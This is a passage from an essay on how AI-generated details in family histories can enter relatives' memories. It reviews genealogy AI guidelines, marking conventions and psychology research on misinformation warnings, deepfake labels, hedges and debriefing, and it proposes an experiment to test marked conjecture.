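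The versions may still share a mistake. If all of them include a tearful mother, she will look like an established fact even though no record mentions her. Counting how many versions agree doesn't help either. If the name Carlo appears in eight out of ten, that shows only how often the model chooses it, perhaps because it is a common name. Users may also pick the invented version they like best.

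The family can rule on facts that matter, as Renze did on four points about her own life. A good form would record the disputed detail, the answer, who gave it, and whether that person saw the event, heard about it or worked it out. It would also accept "I don't know". Rosa's niece would name Carlo from hearsay. If Pietro's son says Pietro carried the trunk, the form should keep both answers.

A ruling can be wrong, and it is much less useful if the tool saves only the name and not how the niece knew it. The tool must also apply the ruling to every later draft. Memory systems often missed such changes in the HaluMem test, so a family could reject Carlo in one chapter and find him again in the next.

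### The genealogy coalition's rules

The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy drew up five principles for AI in general: accuracy, disclosure, privacy, education and compliance. Its *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025) records that the US National Genealogical Society adopted them in full in May 2025.

Two of the five guidelines, accuracy and disclosure, apply directly to conjecture. Under accuracy, genealogists check AI output against other records and acknowledge credible sources. Under disclosure, they say when AI has materially influenced the content, "as context requires". David Ouimette of FamilySearch said at the RootsTech conference in March 2026 that disclosure helps others evaluate the research, according to Church News' *Researchers provide genealogists and members guidelines for responsible AI use* (2026). The public also seems to want disclosure. Polmanarkivet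 cites a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which 81% wanted museums and similar institutions to disclose their use of AI, at least for interpretive content.

But disclosing the use of AI doesn't show readers which details are guesses. A note that AI helped with Rosa's page applies equally to the promise she wrote down and the tears a model added. It also misses guesses people make without AI, such as the niece's.

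The coalition's rules for pictures are more specific. Its statement of 5 November 2025, which appears in the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026), covers images of dead people, historical photographs and images of records. Suppose the granddaughter asks an image generator to repair the torn corner, and it returns a clean sheet with a complete date in something like Rosa's handwriting. The three guidelines would apply as follows:

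| Guideline | What it requires | For the repaired letter |
|---|---|---|
| Always label | A visible, readable label that the image is modified or generated | "Corner generated by AI" across the picture or beside it |
| Always cite | A reference to the original and a note of the change, ideally with the process and specific edits | Where the torn letter is, which tool she used and what she asked it to do |
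| Use as illustration, not evidence | No use of the image to prove identity, time or place | Nobody may cite the picture for the year |

The third guideline is the strongest, because it limits the damage even when the label is vague. Only the second leads a reader back to the torn original, where the digit is missing. The outside organisations that endorsed the coalition's work, including the Board for Certification of Genealogists, endorsed only the five principles, not this statement, so the image rules have less formal backing.

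### Marks that don't survive copying

Families copy, print and shorten what they receive, and many marks disappear on the way.

| Mark | Copied as plain text | Printed in black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Square brackets | Stays | Stays |
| A hedge with its reason | Stays, if the copier takes the whole sentence | Stays |
| TEI certainty value | Lost, unless software has turned it into a question mark | Lost, with the same exception |
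| Coloured text for imagined parts | Lost | Hard or impossible to see |
| A clickable source | Usually lost | Lost, unless printed as a note |
| A label beside a picture | Lost if someone copies only the picture | Lost if someone crops it |

Even brackets can be lost if a search engine ignores punctuation, since 194[7?] then becomes 1947. A model later asked to "make this flow better" may also remove "probably" as clutter. A well-designed tool would keep a separate record of which claims are conjecture and check every new draft against it.

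For a page that relatives will pass around, the safest mark is therefore one written into the sentence it qualifies. The granddaughter's finished account of the letter might read:

> Rosa's letter to Nina is dated Sunday 9 March, probably 1947. The last digit of the year is torn off, and the only other year that fits, 1941, was during the war. Rosa wrote down when her ship would leave, but that part of the page is missing. She wrote that her brother would carry her trunk and had promised not to cry. The letter doesn't name him, but he was likely Carlo. The baptism register lists only two brothers, and a niece had heard that the other one, Pietro, was already in Argentina. I like to imagine that he cried anyway.

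## Whether marks and corrections protect memory

The granddaughter's account of the letter ends with her openly imagining that the brother cried. A cousin who reads it today will know that nobody recorded any tears, but in a year she may remember the tears and forget the words "I like to imagine". Nobody seems to have tested this with family histories, but psychologists have spent decades warning people about false details, and researchers have recently tried hedges on AI answers and labels on generated videos.

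### Warnings just before a memory test

Most of this research follows the stop-sign experiment but adds a warning, just before the memory test, about the misleading account. Blank and Launay (2014) combined 25 such papers in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*. The table gives averages from experiments that compared warned and unwarned people directly.

| | No warning | Warning |
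|---|---|---|
| Accepted a false detail that the account had suggested | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| Accepted a false detail that it had not suggested | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| Difference made by the account | 24.6 points | 9.1 points |

The warnings therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the misinformation effect. When the effect is measured in odds instead of percentages, they cut it to 43% of its original size. A much larger review, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, covers 480 studies and also finds that later warnings significantly reduce the effect. But results vary a lot between studies. Higham (2017) lists six studies in which warnings eliminated the effect and six in which it remained strong.

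Precise warnings did not work significantly better than vague ones. Telling people why the false details were there seemed to help most. In three studies, experimenters explained the purpose of the deception before the test, and no significant effect of the false details remained. That result is promising but uncertain, because it was only marginally significant in Blank and Launay's stricter analysis. A memoir tool could easily give such an explanation ("the program added the orange peel because scenes like this usually contain small gestures").

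These results probably overstate how well a mark in a family history protects memory. The warning came immediately before the test, so nobody had time to forget it, whereas the cousin gets no reminder just before she tells her children about the harbour. Most of the tests also took place within an hour of the misleading account, and only one paper included a delay as long as five weeks.

A mark has the advantage that the reader sees it while reading. Blank and Launay describe a 1982 experiment in which people were told that an inexperienced police cadet had written the account. This warning reduced the misinformation effect only when people heard it before reading.

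### Fiction and imagined events

People can also absorb material they know is invented. In the 2000s, the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues gave people short stories that contained false claims about the real world. The readers knew the stories were fiction but later gave some of the false claims as answers to general-knowledge questions. Warning them beforehand that the stories contained errors did not help. They did better, though still not perfectly, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error.

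Readers of a story labeled "fiction" know that its characters are invented, but not whether its geography or history is. A note that a family history contains "some imagined scenes" likewise doesn't identify which parts are invented.

Picturing an unlikely childhood event can make people slightly more confident that it happened, even if nobody claims it did. This effect is called *imagination inflation*. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) also cites experiments in which people repeatedly imagined performing an action and later believed they had done it.

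Imagery appears to have a larger effect when people think the event was real. Brewin and Andrews found that in studies that tried to implant a childhood memory, an average of 46.3% of participants reported some recollection when the procedure included guided imagery, compared with 26.8% when it didn't. The two averages come from different studies, so imagery may not explain the whole gap.

When the cousin reads "I like to imagine that he cried", she can tell that the tears are a guess, but the wording also encourages her to picture them. On this evidence, one reading poses little risk to her memory, though the risk might grow if the family rereads the page every Christmas.

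### How a detail could outlast its label

A mark might lose its effect over time through a failure of source monitoring, in which a reader remembers a detail but forgets that it was a guess. A reader can easily picture a man weeping at a harbour, but the word "perhaps" adds nothing to that picture. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own after a week, which fits this explanation, although those ideas carried no warning.

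If the explanation is right, a mark should work well at first and then weaken, and the people who come to believe the detail should mostly be those who have forgotten that it was marked.

Some labels last much longer than this suggests. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a child. As an adult, he learned that she had made the story up. He could still picture the attack vividly but no longer believed it had happened.

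In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, 106 of 377 people (28%) reported remembering something they no longer believed had happened. One person remembered being chased by geese at an eighth birthday party but suspected that the scene came from television. On average, people had believed these memories for nine years and had stopped believing them about 12 years before the study. The study can't show how often corrections last, because anyone who had forgotten a correction would have reported the memory as an ordinary one.

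The explanation also can't account for a label that fails while people still remember it. Recent experiments with generated video found exactly that.

### Labels on generated video

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a *deepfake*, a realistic fake video, of a fictional local official admitting he had taken a bribe. They also filmed a real version with an actor. Before watching one of these videos, some people read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many then judged the official guilty and gave the video as a reason.

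| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in a control group whose video had background noise covering the confession. The specific warning therefore helped a lot, but much of the video's influence remained.

Across three experiments, 129 people saw a warning and a deepfake and then agreed that the video was fake. About half of them (64) still relied on it to judge the person guilty. Disbelief in the warning can't explain their judgments, and neither can forgetting, because they answered within minutes.

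The set-up may explain some of this result. The official was invented for the experiment, so people may have treated the video as a clue in a story. If a story mentions a secretly filmed confession, it isn't absurd to guess that the man is guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

A larger test gave a similar result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), two experiments with 1,250 people each used a deepfake video of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the video still thought him guiltier than people who never saw it. In the second experiment, some people also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The voiceover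 and warning together only halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. If they have no other suspect, they may keep using the accusation even after learning that it is fake. This could be a serious problem for family history, where a model's guess is often the only account of what happened. Rosa's letter doesn't describe her departure, so a reader who wants to picture it may use the tears even if they are labeled as invented.

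If so, offering an alternative might protect readers better than a stronger warning. An account that names both Carlo and Pietro, with the evidence for each, gives the reader more than a single guess to fill the gap. Nobody has tested this with family stories.

### First-person hedges, general notices and marks on one detail

The wording of a hedge also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and some groups saw hedges in half of its answers. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

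Kim and colleagues put hedges on both right and wrong answers, so the hedges didn't show which answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, so the hedges probably helped by prompting them to check, but Rosa's descendants usually have no other source to check.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares many phrasings by how often people relied on the answer that followed.

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
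|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

The percentages come in steps of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences mean little. But "most likely" had nearly the same effect as "I'm sure", so a genealogist who writes that the brother was "likely Carlo" may leave readers almost as confident as if she had stated it as fact. It is probably safer to write "We don't know which brother, but it may have been Carlo".

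Both experiments measured what people did with the hedge in front of them. Neither tested what they remembered later.

A general notice can reduce trust in true material too. The general warning about deepfakes made people less sure of the official's guilt even when they had watched the real video. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people were told before watching five videos that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the single deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video.

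Notices about generated text may not protect memory much either. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning that AI systems can make errors did not, by itself, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. The warning did make a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the article's influence. A line at the front of a family history saying that AI helped write it may therefore help mainly by preparing readers for a specific correction.

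Marking a single detail avoids casting doubt on the whole page. The main danger is the *implied truth effect*, in which people take the absence of a label as a sign of accuracy. If a memoir tool marks the brother's tears but misses the orange peel, readers may trust the peel more than they would on an unmarked page. The effect doesn't appear in every study, but it is a good reason not to use a tool that finds only some of its own inventions.

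The best mark on present evidence is probably a first-person hedge that is attached to the particular detail and gives a reason. This conclusion combines results from separate experiments on medical questions, trivia and video, and none of the experiments compared all three kinds of mark directly.

### Teaching people to doubt a memory

Sometimes a relative already believes an invented detail by the time it is marked. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tried to undo false childhood memories without saying which events were false. They first tried to implant such memories in 52 people, with help from the participants' parents. By the third interview, 27% of those under mild suggestion and 56% of those under heavy suggestion had a false memory.

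The interviewers then reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained how false memories form. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly their levels at the first interview, while true memories were affected much less.

Belief in the false event persisted more than false memories did. According to Greene and colleagues, about 60% of the heavy-suggestion group still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, only 5% of participants had a false memory, though about a quarter still accepted or remembered the event. The researchers had told everyone the truth by then, so the later fall can't be credited to the teaching alone.

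A similar lesson failed completely in Bücken and colleagues' experiment. They asked nearly 300 people, mostly students, which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, they showed each person five events that he or she had supposedly confirmed, including one the person had denied, such as breaking something valuable in a shop. Everyone then did an imagination exercise.

The next day, half of the participants took a short course on false memories, with exercises in distinguishing what they had seen from what they had heard or imagined. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the untrained group said they believed or remembered the false event.

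The results may differ from Oeberst's because the suggestion came from a different source. Her participants could decide that a parent's story had misled them. In the later experiment, the false event seemed to come from the participants' own earlier answers, which they had little reason to doubt. A reminder that other people can plant memories may therefore do little to help someone who mistakes a generated chapter for their own account.

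### Telling people the truth

Greene and colleagues tested a more direct method, a full debriefing, on the 123 people in the Irish repeat of the mall study. After the second interview, the interviewer told them that the researchers had invented the story of getting lost, explained why, and described how memory can go wrong.

| | Before | Right after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they remembered getting lost | 17 of 123 (14%) | 13 of 118 (11%) | 6 of 101 (6%) |
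| Remembered it or believed it had happened | 81 of 123 (66%) | 17 of 118 (14%) | 12 of 101 (12%) |

Belief in the events fell sharply at once, while the memories took a few days to fade. Most of the memories that remained were like Piaget's memory of his kidnapping, in that people could still picture the event but no longer believed it had happened. After three days, only two people still remembered the event and believed in it, and they may really have got lost on some other occasion as children. The clearest and most detailed false memories were the hardest to remove, which is another reason to worry about vivid prose.

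These results are encouraging for families, since people mostly act on and pass on what they believe. But three days is a short time, and everyone in the study got the debriefing, so the results can't be compared with those of people who heard nothing or got a simpler correction.

### When the family doesn't know either

Both Oeberst's team and Greene's had set up the false event, so they knew what to correct. They relied on parents to confirm that it had never happened, but parents forget too. One parent with four children admitted that it "would be easy to muddle up the various memories". A family may find a generated memoir harder to correct, because there may be nobody alive who knows whether Rosa kept the orange peel.

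The family may still be able to find out where the detail about the peel came from. If the tool kept a record of what it added, the record can show that the program supplied the peel and that nothing the family provided mentions it. That gives them part of what made the debriefing persuasive, even if nobody knows what happened on the ship. An ordinary chatbot conversation can often serve as this record if somebody saves it and compares it with the finished page.

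"We have no source for this" is also a safer correction than "this never happened". Otgaar and colleagues describe experiments in which adults watched a video and then heard that something they had seen in it hadn't happened. Hearing this once had no clear effect, but after hearing it repeatedly, people tended to leave the detail out of their accounts. If Rosa did trade her shoes, a niece who keeps insisting she didn't could lead relatives to leave the trade out when they tell the story.

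### The missing experiment

A direct test would use events from people's own lives and run for months. Researchers might recruit 500 people and interview each about 12 real events, recording what they did and didn't remember. Many participants should be over 65, because most of the experiments above tested students or young adults. Wylie, Patihis and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults*, found that older adults are more susceptible to misleading information than young ones, and that the effect grows with age.

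A model would then write a page about each event. Each page would have one gap that the person could not fill, such as the weather. The researchers would randomly assign each gap to one of three versions.

| Version | What the page might say |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | "It was raining when we left." |
| Marked | "I don't remember the weather, but it may have been raining." |
| Blank | "I don't remember the weather." |

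Each participant would get four pages of each kind. The additions should be trivial. Participants should agree beforehand to read pages that may contain errors and get a full debriefing afterward. Old weather records should be able to confirm some of the guesses later. A good mark should leave readers thinking that rain is possible, so a mark that made them reject true guesses would also fail.

Half of the participants would return after a week and the other half after six months. Each would take the test only once, because in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment the first test seems to have planted false details in the control group. Participants would first retell each event in their own words, which would show whether they keep the "may have been". They would then say whether it had rained, whether they remembered the rain, and where they had learned of it. The blank pages would show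 how often people add rain on their own.

Suppose people accept 15% of the unmarked details, the same share as the participants who reported some memory of the mall story after only reading it. Researchers would need about 680 answers for each version at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10% when details are marked. With four answers per person, they would need about 170 people per date. Recruiting 250 would allow for dropouts and for the likelihood that one person's answers resemble each other.

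If people forget the mark before the detail, the marked pages should give results close to the blank pages after a week and closer to the unmarked pages after six months. That shift should appear mainly among people who no longer remember the mark. If people accept marked details after a week while still remembering the mark, discomfort with gaps explains this better than forgetting does. If the marked pages still match the blank ones after six months, marking a detail with a few words in the sentence is enough to protect memory.

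The researchers should also give the pages to the participants' adult children, who are the people most likely to pass the stories on. Most of them will have no memory of the day to compare with the page.
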